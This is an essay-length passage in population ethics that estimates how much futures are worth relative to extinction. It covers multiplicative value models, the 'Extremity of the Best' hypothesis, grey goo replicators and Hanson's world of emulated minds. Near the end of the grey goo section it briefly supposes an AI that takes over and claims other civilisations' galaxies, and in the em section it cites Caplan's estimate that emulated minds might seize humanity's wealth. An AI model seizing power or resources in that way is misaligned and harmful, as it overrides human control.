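This argument could also apply between humans, because their values differ too. Some people, including friends of Carlsmith, see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that provides perfect illusions. If these people would still think so after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. A hedonist could say the same of Yudkowsky, who cares about variety and truth as well as bliss.

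Even people who seem to share values might see little value in each other's ideal futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. They have much in common today, but the classical utilitarian's ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's might be empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about which pleasures are best. Carlsmith suggests that if one camp wanted to fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and another with "hedonium-2", each might regard the other's ideal future as worthless. The disagreement between egoists is simpler, since each wants good things for themselves.

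Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that we shouldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves after reading a book that slightly changed our values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips, and he presents the extreme view partly to show that the simple argument needs to change.

The argument might not apply between humans if their values would converge after enough reflection, but Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another possible answer is that no single person will ever control everything. People already live alongside others whose ideal universe they would hate, and they rely on laws and checks on power to prevent it from coming about. Carlsmith thinks this is important but not enough by itself. If some agents wanted staples and others wanted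 thumbtacks, a balance of power between them would produce a mixture of the two.

Value fragility therefore affects both R and K, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. Suppose someone's values are so fragile that a typical human future would be worth only 0.002 to them, and a typical future after a catastrophe would be worth 0.001. R is tiny but still half of K. Anyone who uses fragility to set R at zero needs to explain why the same argument doesn't reduce K almost as much.

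### Adding values and multiplying them

Whether a single loss can ruin a future depends partly on how the parts of value combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, knowledge and fairness. We could average the scores, so that strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another, or we could multiply them.

| Future | Average of the scores | Product of the scores |
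|---|---|---|
| All five factors at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.0066 |
| All five factors at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.010 |

When one of five factors falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the average falls by about a fifth and the product by almost 99 per cent. If value is the product of the factors, a future that does poorly on all five is better than one that does very well on four and fails on the fifth.

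Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many moral views combine values in something like the second way. Even the total view does. It multiplies the number of lives by their average welfare, so an enormous population adds almost nothing if its average welfare is almost zero. On views on which welfare isn't all that matters, a future of happy, free people could fall far short of the ideal if they were all copies of one another, as could a future with many kinds of happy beings who lacked autonomy.

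In the toy model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, each independently and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each added factor halves the expected value of the product. With five factors, the expected value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. The median future is worth about 0.009, and one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which counts as the best feasible future in the model, is worth about 0.48.

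We divide these figures by 0.48 to put them on the usual scale, where the best feasible future has a value of 1. The expected value is then about 0.065, which happens to fall within MacAskill's range of 5 to 10 per cent for K. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. If we averaged the five scores instead of multiplying them, about 69 per cent of futures would reach that level.

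These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If a society that handled one factor well always handled the others equally well, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03. If the factors were independent but never fell below 0.5, it would be 0.75^5, or about 0.24. With ten of the original factors instead of five, it would be about 0.001. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether love and friendship count as one or two.

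Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two comparisons in support of the model. Wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were the product of several factors, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. And someone whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the average than to the best. The first comparison is weak evidence because we can infer little from how people accumulate money about how the parts of a good life combine. The second supports the idea that one serious problem can remove much of a life's value, but a life near the average is still worth far more than nothing.

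Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that serious flaws are easy to introduce, even in a rich and free society whose members are content. Such a society might treat conscious digital beings as mere software, or ban the most valuable experiences as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. On many moral views, the present world already contains a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion object to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone in the world object to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. But Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that, on these views, a significant fraction of the world's potential value is lost. A flaw that halved the value of one factor would halve the value of the whole, which would leave R far above zero.

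A reviewer of the essay objected that the factors in the model can never be negative. Humanity might spread suffering animals to other planets, ignore the interests of digital minds or punish wrongdoers far too harshly, and the result could be worse than extinction. Suppose four of the factors still run from 0 to 1 but the fifth, average welfare, is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The expected value of the future is then 0.5^4 × 0 = 0 instead of 0.03. When welfare is negative, success on the other factors makes the future worse. If welfare is −0.5 and the other four factors are at 0.9, the future is worth about −0.33. If one of those four is population size and it is only 0.1, the future is worth about −0.04.

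We can't let every factor take negative values, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, and a future with both misery and injustice would count as good. The model works better if one factor determines whether the future is good or bad and the others determine how good or bad it is.

### Could the best use of resources be a thousand times better?

A future that keeps every part of human values might also be worth almost nothing on the scale from 0 to 1. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit, and the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that used its resources differently could be happy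 and free and still achieve only a small part of the possible value.

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the strongest version of this idea "Extremity of the Best". The definition starts with all the ways in which people in the future are likely to use resources if humanity avoids extinction in the near term. The efficiency of each use is the moral value it produces per unit of resources. The definition then excludes harmful uses and any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average among uses that come within 10 per cent of the very best.

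If this is true, a future in which nobody aims for the best use will probably be worth less than 0.001. But a small group that did aim for it could make a large difference. Suppose the group controlled 1 per cent of all resources and used them in the best way, while everyone else's uses were a thousandth as good. The group would contribute 0.01 and everyone else 0.00099, so the group would produce over 90 per cent of the total value.

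One argument for Extremity of the Best is that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so almost any arrangement people are likely to make will be nearly worthless too. MacAskill and Assadi reject this because the same reasoning would show that General Motors is extremely unlikely to build a working car. Almost no arrangement of metal and plastic is a working car, but the company doesn't choose arrangements at random. Future people won't either, and many of the reasons for their choices will have something to do with what is good.

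The argument about slightly wrong values may have a similar problem because it compares the result of extreme optimisation to a random arrangement. An optimiser doesn't choose at random, so the comparison holds only if its goals have become unrelated to value. That may be true of an optimiser that maximises paperclips, but it is much less obvious for one that maximises people's happiness using a slightly wrong definition of happiness.

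A few uses of resources could be much better than the rest and still not meet the thousandfold standard. Suppose that the efficiency of the beneficial uses follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the most efficient use is one in a million. If each standard deviation above the median multiplies efficiency by 2.7, the best uses are only about 70 times as good as the average of the others. If each multiplies it by 7.4, they are about 2,000 times as good, which meets the standard. MacAskill and Assadi add that physics limits how much value any unit of resources can produce, because it limits how much computation those resources can support.

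Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses of resources will probably be far better than the rest, and conclude that most futures will achieve less than half of the value possible. That conclusion could be true even if Extremity of the Best is false. A future that used its resources a tenth as well as possible would be worth 0.1, which is well short of half but a hundred times as much as a future worth 0.001.

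### Evidence from intense experiences

If pleasure and pain are what matter, we can look for evidence in how much human experiences vary. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If he meant five seconds and we take him literally, that bliss was about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either writer would have accepted such a trade.

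Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, proposed that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. To test this, they used a 2019 online survey with 97 usable responses. Participants described their most intense pleasures and pains, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest. The median estimate was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reasoned that if intensity typically doubles from one level to the next, it takes only six or seven steps to multiply it by a hundred.

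Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. The survey answers fitted a lognormal distribution of intensity better than a normal distribution, in which extreme experiences are much rarer. Participants' ratings showed a smaller gap between experiences than their estimates did. The median rating was 9.6 for the strongest pleasure and 8.5 for the second strongest, far less than a twofold difference. The researchers suggest that people rate very intense experiences close together at the top of a 0-to-10 scale.

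People may instead exaggerate when they describe how many times better something was. The paper acknowledges this possibility, and some participants gave answers that made no mathematical sense. The gap between someone's two strongest experiences may also be larger than the gaps between milder ones, so covering the whole range would take more steps. And a hundredfold difference between the mildest and strongest human experiences would not show that the best possible use of resources is a thousand times better than likely ones.

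Research on perception offers some evidence on the other side. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of its strength. Under the related Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light's intensity makes it seem brighter by about the same amount. If pleasure worked this way, adding resources to a single experience would bring smaller and smaller gains.

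Berkovich and Meiran's *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* (2023) found that awareness of pleasant feelings follows Weber's law, but did not find this for unpleasant feelings. Their follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law* (2024), reports that the law can hold for both, depending on how researchers ask the question. PsyPost's article on the first study, *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, notes that the participants were a very small group, almost all young women, and that pictures can produce only a limited range of emotions.

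Even if Weber's law holds within each kind of experience, some kinds could be enormously better than others. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a parent for whom holding a new baby could be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if a parent of twins gets less than double the joy from holding both. The law also describes the minds that exist now. Humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and people who could build new kinds of minds might find ways to produce far greater joy.

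MacAskill and Assadi also consider intuitions about a choice between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to think that the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times as good as the best moments of their life. MacAskill and Assadi find the first option better, or at least not clearly worse. But we may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. The choice also compares that experience with the best moments of a human life, and likely future uses of resources might be much less valuable than those moments.

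Other theories of welfare make the question even harder. If a being wants its ideal life far more strongly than any human wants anything, we don't know how to compare its satisfaction with ours. We also don't know how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about Extremity of the Best.

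Being agnostic doesn't justify giving ordinary good futures a value of zero. Suppose we think it equally likely that ordinary uses of resources are a tenth as good as the best use or a thousandth as good. If we give the best use a value of 1 in both cases, ordinary uses have an expected value of (0.1 + 0.001) ÷ 2, or about 0.05. But if we give ordinary uses a value of 1, the best use is worth 10 or 1,000. Its expected value is then 505, and ordinary uses are worth about 0.002 of that.

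MacAskill and Assadi warn that the second method gives too much weight to extreme possibilities. We could add the hypothesis that the best use is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary ones, then another that it is ten billion times better. Unless our confidence in each hypothesis fell at least as fast as the multiples grew, the expected value of the best use would increase without limit, and the relative value of every ordinary future would shrink towards zero.

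## Is anything of value left in a grey goo future?

Grey goo is the future that seems easiest to value at exactly zero, because nobody lives in it. This makes it a good case for checking whether anything besides welfare has value, and whether extinction itself is worth zero.

### From free replicators to desktop factories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that could build with atomic precision, Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He didn't think that outcompeting natural life would make them valuable, and wrote that they might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

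In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest replicator able to live on biomass would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one such machine and its descendants could convert the biosphere into more replicators in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

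Heat would slow grey goo down. Building each kilogram of machinery would probably release about 100 million joules, so goo that grew too quickly would boil or burn its food. If it warmed the planet by only about 4°C, it would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, which would give people time to notice and respond. Sulphur is also so scarce in living things that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. The machines could not consume the whole planet, because the natural radioactivity of ordinary rock supplies less than a hundred-billionth of the power they would need.

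Freitas thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody needs them. A factory the size of a desktop printer could make products more simply and efficiently without self-copying machines, so manufacturers have no reason to do the difficult work of building a free replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he accepted that physical law doesn't forbid it.

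The paper's argument is narrower than the headline of one report on it, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). It shows that manufacturers have no use for free replicators, but someone who wanted a weapon might still build them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen finds it plausible that some form of goo would be easy to make and hard to stop. He points out that something similar has happened on Earth at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone could and would build such a thing. We can ask what the result would be worth, however unlikely it is.

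### What the replicators themselves are worth

If the replicators feel nothing, they have no welfare according to hedonism. They also have none on an objective list view, because knowledge and friendship need someone to have them, and a machine that copies itself by a fixed procedure has no projects to succeed at.

Preference-satisfactionists can't dismiss grey goo as quickly, because a replicator behaves as though it wants to make copies of itself and usually succeeds. By Freitas's figures, the finished goo would weigh about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms and each of the smallest machines about 1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms, so there could be 7 × 10^32 of them. If behaviour were enough for a desire, grey goo would contain more satisfied desires than all of human history. The obvious reply is that getting an outcome can be good for a being only if the being in some sense cares about it, and a thermostat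 can keep a room at 20 degrees without caring whether the room is warm.

Having zero welfare is different from having no welfare. The difference doesn't matter on the total view, since both add zero to the sum. On a critical-level view, however, a life with zero welfare falls below the threshold and makes the world worse. If we counted the replicators as such lives, their huge number would make grey goo far worse than extinction. It is more sensible to leave them out of the population, as we do with stones.

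### Surviving life and renewed evolution

Goo that consumed everything on the surface might still leave life underground. Freitas reports that nearly half of all biomass may be bacteria, some living in rock as deep as three kilometres. Replicators could not easily grow there because there is little oxygen for burning fuel.

Bacteria have no welfare on any of the three accounts, but they could have descendants that do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that if humans died out, other species would probably survive and might produce a new civilisation. This is much more likely after a pandemic that kills only humans than after grey goo. Evolution took around three billion years to get from microbes to animals, far longer than the Earth is likely to stay habitable. The machines might also still cover the surface.

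If the chance of a new civilisation after grey goo is one in a thousand, and such a civilisation would be worth 0.05, the possibility adds 0.00005 to the expected value of the goo future. That is 1/2,000 of K if K is again 0.1.

Evolution might also start from the machines. Nielsen's comparison with the origin of life is relevant because the first living things had no minds either, and we descend from them. For minds to evolve again, the replicators would need a lasting source of energy, such as sunlight, and copying errors that later copies inherited. Engineers could prevent this by making the machines check every copy against the original, since goo that copied itself perfectly would remain mindless.

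The return of animals would not necessarily be good either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that most small animals live very briefly and die painfully, and they think the average welfare of wild animals may be negative. If so, a new animal kingdom that never produced a civilisation could lower the value of the future.

### Order without anyone to value it

Some environmental ethicists believe that living things or ecosystems have value even if nobody experiences or benefits from them. In a well-known thought experiment, the last human alive destroys every remaining plant. Many people think this would be wrong, even though no person or animal would be left to miss the plants. If intricate natural order is valuable in itself, perhaps intricate artificial order is too.

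Much depends on which feature of the plants we value. Forests contain many species that depend on each other and have a long shared history. Goo would replace all of this with one design, repeated 7 × 10^32 times. Anyone who values diversity should therefore think grey goo is much worse than a pandemic that leaves the forests standing.

A harder case is the view that every living thing, even a bacterium, has a good of its own. Like bacteria, replicators take in energy, reproduce and, if designed to, repair themselves. The finished goo could contain over a hundred times as many replicators as there are bacteria on Earth, a number Freitas gives as about 5 × 10^30. Someone who thinks bacteria matter morally can reply that a machine's goals, unlike an organism's, belong to its makers. This reply is weaker if the goo begins to evolve, because later generations would have goals that no engineer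 gave them.

We could avoid these questions by valuing order itself, wherever it comes from. Value would then grow with the amount of ordered matter, and filling the galaxies with replicators might be close to the best feasible future. Few people who want to protect a forest would accept this. They may instead hold that order is worth only a little and that its value soon reaches a limit, in which case grey goo could be worth slightly more than zero. This still wouldn't be a reason to prefer it to quiet extinction, which would leave the living world in place.

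### Minds made out of goo

In 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander described an economy of digital agents in which competition removes everything unproductive, perhaps including consciousness. In the most extreme version, the agents are tiny and extremely fast and act almost entirely by reflex. Scientists who captured a one-metre ball of this economy would see a region of space that seemed to follow its own laws of physics, and might not realise that it contained agents.

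Alexander then asked what could arise within those laws. In Conway's Game of Life, the squares of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and some of the resulting patterns copy themselves. Patterns in the economy might do the same. An agent could be part of such a pattern, as a water molecule is part of a wave, without giving up any profit, so competition between agents would not remove the patterns. If the patterns also varied and competed, they could evolve and might eventually become conscious. They could then study the goo as we study matter, without ever learning that it had once been an economy.

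One reader objected that if competition eliminates minds among the small agents, it should also eliminate them among the larger patterns. Alexander answered that the small agents could manage without much thought because superintelligent minds had already worked out the best behaviour for them, while the patterns would have no such help. Even so, he thought the patterns might one day build their own economy, and that competition might then eliminate their minds too.

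Alexander presented all this as wild speculation. It is even less likely in grey goo than in his economy, because his agents trade, specialise and respond to each other for billions of years, while Drexler's replicators only copy themselves, and many would stop when the raw material ran out. Alexander also noted that each new level of patterns would be smaller and slower than the one below, so the same resources would support less thought.

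Ordinary matter has already produced life and minds once, so it can do what Alexander hoped his goo might do. The possibility of new minds is therefore a reason to prefer grey goo to quiet extinction only if goo is more likely to produce them than the living world it consumed, and there is no reason to believe that it is.

### Other civilisations and the baseline

Some other civilisation might one day settle the part of space that humanity would have reached. If the goo stays on Earth, the value of that civilisation belongs in the baseline (what the universe would contain without us), not in the value of the grey goo future. The same civilisation would arrive after any other kind of extinction and would find almost exactly the same resources.

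Goo that spreads through space is different because it could use up those resources first. Suppose K is 0.1 and other civilisations would eventually take 70 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. The table shows the value of the three outcomes if those civilisations use the resources as well as humanity would have, half as well, or in a way that does half as much harm as humanity would have done good.

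| Outcome | No other civilisation | Used as well | Used half as well | Used harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet extinction | 0 | 0.07 | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| Goo that stays on Earth | 0 | 0.07 | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| Goo that spreads through space | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the same in every column. Spreading goo has zero value in itself, but it is worse than quiet extinction whenever it keeps out a civilisation that would have done some good.

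The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* also compares a nanotechnology disaster that leaves space open with an AI that takes over and expands. In its example, each civilisation begins in a group of 100 galaxies and could also reach its neighbours' galaxies. After a nanotechnology disaster on Earth, a neighbour could still use our 100 galaxies for something we would value, but an expanding AI would probably take them for itself.

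One commenter on the post estimated that preventing the AI takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction, if aliens would use space as well as we would and the AI's use of it would be worth nothing. The figures in the table give a similar ratio for spreading goo. Preventing goo gains 0.1, while preventing quiet extinction gains only 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.03. If aliens would use the resources only half as well as we would, preventing quiet extinction gains 0.065 and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

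The commenter assumed that whoever reaches a region of space first can keep it. The goo would do less harm if later arrivals could clear it away. If other civilisations are so rare that none would ever reach our part of the universe, they make no difference. Spreading goo would also need abilities that Freitas's replicators lack, since they consume living matter such as forests and would find none between the stars.

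We know very little about whether other civilisations would do any good. The post suggests that aliens might value fun and learning because evolution would favour these values in them, as it did in us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less hopeful, since the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. They add that anyone who expects humans to do more harm than good in space should expect even worse from aliens. The last column of the table applies to such a person, for whom goo that kept everyone else out would be better than quiet extinction.

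### A 1 per cent chance of consciousness

All of this assumes that the replicators feel nothing. If we are not certain of that, we can multiply the welfare they would have if they were conscious by the chance that they are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss this method for animals, and cite an Open Philanthropy Project estimate that cows have an 80 per cent chance of being conscious. If the chance for replicators were 1 per cent, we would count 1 per cent of the welfare they would have if they were conscious.

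Even a very small weight for each machine adds up, because there are so many of them. If a conscious replicator had only a billion-billionth as much welfare at stake as a person, 7 × 10^32 replicators would matter as much as 7 × 10^14 people. Multiplying by 1 per cent reduces this to 7 × 10^12 people, which is still over 800 times the number alive today. This is almost nothing compared with the best feasible future, which might contain 10^52 lives, but goo that spread through space could matter on that scale too.

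Suppose that spreading goo would be worth 0.5 if its machines were conscious and had good lives. A 1 per cent chance of this adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the expected value, or a twentieth of K. If their lives were equally bad, the same 1 per cent would subtract 0.005. If good and bad lives were equally likely, the two would cancel out, but only because we assumed that their values were equal in size. If the bad case were worth −2 instead of −0.5, the expected value would change by 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.0075.

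Small changes in how we weigh different minds can also change whether a future's value is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which humans take animals with them into space. The total was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. Replicators have no neurons, so neither measure applies to them. The chance that they are conscious depends on whether a simple onboard computer is enough for experience.

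We have some idea of why animals feel what they feel. Pain helps an animal avoid injury, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made suffering more intense than pleasure. Nobody knows whether a designed machine would have the same imbalance, or any feelings that matched its successes and failures. If it did, a large share of the machines could suffer, because when a population keeps doubling, about half of all the machines that ever exist appear in the last doubling, just as the raw materials run out. But perhaps a replicator without raw materials would simply switch off, and would only ever feel satisfaction at making a copy.

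## What is a world of emulated minds worth?

We don't know whether a replicator could feel anything. An em is a much stronger candidate for consciousness, because it reproduces the signals of a particular human brain and behaves like the person it came from. If ems are conscious, we can't give their world a value of zero on the grounds that nobody lives there. Its value then depends on how good their lives are, how we add those lives up, and whether they would remain useful to the economy that created them.

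### How cheap copying lowers wages

Hanson's argument in *The Age of Em* starts from the cost of running an emulated mind, or em. An em needs computer hardware, energy and cooling, and their cost is roughly proportional to its speed. Suppose running an em costs $1 an hour and an hour of its work sells for $10. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people make more copies. The copies compete for the same jobs, and the wage falls until it is close to $1 and making another copy is no longer profitable. If ems later become twice as productive, most of the gain goes into supporting more of them.

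Thomas Malthus made a similar prediction about humans. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains why the rise in incomes over the last two centuries doesn't refute him. Incomes rose because people had fewer children than they could support, and because children take many years to grow up. Copied ems are adults from the start. If the number of ems doubled every week while the economy doubled every month, four weeks would bring 16 times as many ems but only about twice as much output, so income per head would fall to an eighth. Bostrom adds that a welfare scheme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt unless copying were limited.

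A reader of an Econlib (2016) post about the book asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible, since copying is not a side effect of anything they enjoy. Most ems need not want this. A few people who were happy to copy themselves without limit would be enough, because their copies would share this attitude and soon outnumber everyone else. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks this would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

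Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. In a comment on an online review of *The Age of Em*, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that ems (emulated minds) typically live about 10 per cent above subsistence. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, but the typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience this as one or two thousand years.

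Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. Progress in AI since 2016 makes this order look much less likely. In his book, he calls brain emulations the likely source of the next economic era, sometime in the next century or so, but in *When Simulations Replace Reality* he told Horgan only that the scenario had at least a 1 per cent chance of happening. The question of value doesn't depend on the forecast, because it arises for any conscious workers who are cheap to copy.

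### What ems keep and what they lose

Employers want copies of the best workers, so most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. If there were ten trillion ems and most belonged to these clans, an average clan would have nearly ten billion members. He thinks these ems would be about as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and unusually calm and conscientious. They might work 12 hours of each subjective day.

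Much of ordinary human life survives in this world, partly because it helps people work together. Ems talk, tease and swear at each other. They sing in groups, fall in love and have friends whose loyalty they value. They take pride in their work, and clans boast about their members' achievements. In their free time they enjoy spectacularly beautiful virtual places, and they need never be hungry or ill. Hanson thinks the mental features most likely to last are those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals. He thinks brains are too complicated for engineers to remove much without damaging the rest.

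Ems may care less about art, sex and parenting, and children are rare. They have less leisure, travel and variety than people in rich countries today, and more respect for hierarchy and religion. Hanson compares this culture to that of farmers before the industrial era. A hedonist would see no loss if work felt as good as the pleasures it replaced. On an objective list view, ems lose some of the value of art and parenthood but keep friendship and achievement. Most of these changes weaken a desire rather than remove it, so they threaten less of a future's value than the losses in Yudkowsky's examples.

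The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson makes ems too human. In a 2016 critique on Econlib, he asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's details about em society would be wrong. Such people could still be conscious and content, so Caplan's point casts more doubt on how rich their lives would be than on whether those lives would be worth living.

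### Hanson's ratings and Caplan's objection

Caplan also asked Hanson to rate three futures and published his answers on Econlib (2016). The scale runs from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best).

| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| Humanity reaches the em stage, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

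Caplan was appalled that Hanson treated imminent human extinction as "a minor cost of progress". He said extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew. He could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile this horror with his ratings.

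Hanson answered that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. Bostrom estimated that 10^52 lives are possible. If ten points stand for that many good lives, a tenth of a point stands for 10^50. On the total view, eight billion deaths would lower the rating by less than 10^−40 of a point. Hanson must therefore either give biological humans far more weight than the total view does or expect their extinction to damage the rest of the future too.

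The economists Caplan and Hanson disagree mainly about whether emulated minds would be conscious. On Econlib in 2016, Caplan asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious, and added that if they were, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish". Hanson replied that Caplan's horror makes sense only if minds must be made of particular atoms to matter. One reader of the exchange compared replacing brain cells with chips to replacing arms with better artificial ones. The comparison works only if the chips produce the same experiences as the cells, which Caplan doubts.

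Hanson's score of 5 covers whatever comes after the em era, not just the era itself. We can convert it roughly to the scale from 0 to 1 by assuming that the best feasible future scores 10 and immediate extinction scores between 0 and 2. Reaching the em stage is then worth between (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375 and 5/10 = 0.5, far more than the 0.011 that the em world needed to be worth in the earlier choice between gambles.

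On the total view, almost none of that value could come from the era Hanson describes. Ten trillion ems who think a thousand times faster than humans would experience 2 × 10^16 years in two calendar years. That equals 2 × 10^14 lives of a century each, compared with 10^52 lives in the best case. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on the civilisation that the ems would leave behind. If low wages and copying continued forever, we would have to value that permanent em world instead.

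Caplan doubted that humans would survive even the first year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the risk would be about 40 per cent per human year. His figure requires about a hundred em generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed, a human year would contain only 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, and the risk would be 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 per cent. Hanson said he was offering "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He argued that ems might leave humans alone because both would depend on the same legal and financial systems, much as workers today don't rob retirees.

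Hanson thinks humans could become rich even while owning a falling share of a fast-growing economy. Bostrom is less hopeful. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his suggestion that most humans in such a world might be very poor and live on what little their savings earn. Someone who cares only about biological humans would judge the em world almost entirely by which forecast is right.

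### Ten billion people or ten trillion ems

Suppose that ems are conscious, and that we must choose between a world of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each and a world of ten trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On the average view, a population's value is the average welfare of its members. On the critical-level view in the table, each life adds its welfare minus a threshold of 2.

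| View | Ten billion people at 100 | Ten trillion ems at 1 | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10^10 × 100 = 10^12 | 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 | Ems |
| Average | 100 | 1 | People |
| Critical-level | 10^10 × (100 − 2) = 9.8 × 10^11 | 10^13 × (1 − 2) = −10^13 | People |

On the total view, the ems' world is ten times as good. On the critical-level view, it is worse than a world with nobody in it, and each additional em makes it worse, even if that em is glad to be alive.

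The critical-level result is very sensitive to how well the ems live. If their welfare were 1.9, their world would be worth −10^12. At 2.1 it would be worth 10^12, slightly more than the world of ten billion people. Nobody can measure welfare that precisely. The total view is less sensitive in this case, because on that view the ems' world is better than the world of ten billion people as long as the ems' welfare is above 0.1.

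On the total view, doubts about whether ems are conscious change the answer only if they are strong. If there is a 20 per cent chance that ems are conscious, and they have no welfare otherwise, their world has an expected value of 2 × 10^12, still twice that of the world of people. The two worlds have equal expected value at 10 per cent. To claim that an infinite number of ems would not make up for human extinction, Caplan would therefore have to be certain that ems feel nothing, or hold that no amount of their welfare could compensate for the loss of humanity.

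A total utilitarian need not favour wages near subsistence. Competition adds ems until making another copy is no longer profitable, which need not produce the greatest total welfare. Suppose that an em whose income is 10 per cent above subsistence has a welfare of 1, and one with twice that income has a welfare of 20. The same resources could support ten trillion of the first kind or five trillion of the second. The second population would have a total welfare of 10^14, ten times that of the first. If the second population were also the best possible use of those resources, and both worlds lasted equally long, the world with the first population would be worth 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

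Copying also makes it unclear how many lives there are to count. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work. A spur is a copy that an em makes at the start of the workday and that retires or ends by the end of the day, often after an hour's task. He thinks ems would regard this as a part of their own life that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

Suppose that an em and its 1,000 spurs have a combined welfare of 300. The total view gives 300 whether they are one person or 1,001 people. A critical-level view with a threshold of 2 per person gives 300 − 2 = 298 if they are one person, but 300 − 2,002 = −1,702 if they are 1,001. The average view gives 300 in the first case and about 0.3 in the second. We would have to settle when a copy becomes a new person before we could use the critical-level or average view to value the em world.

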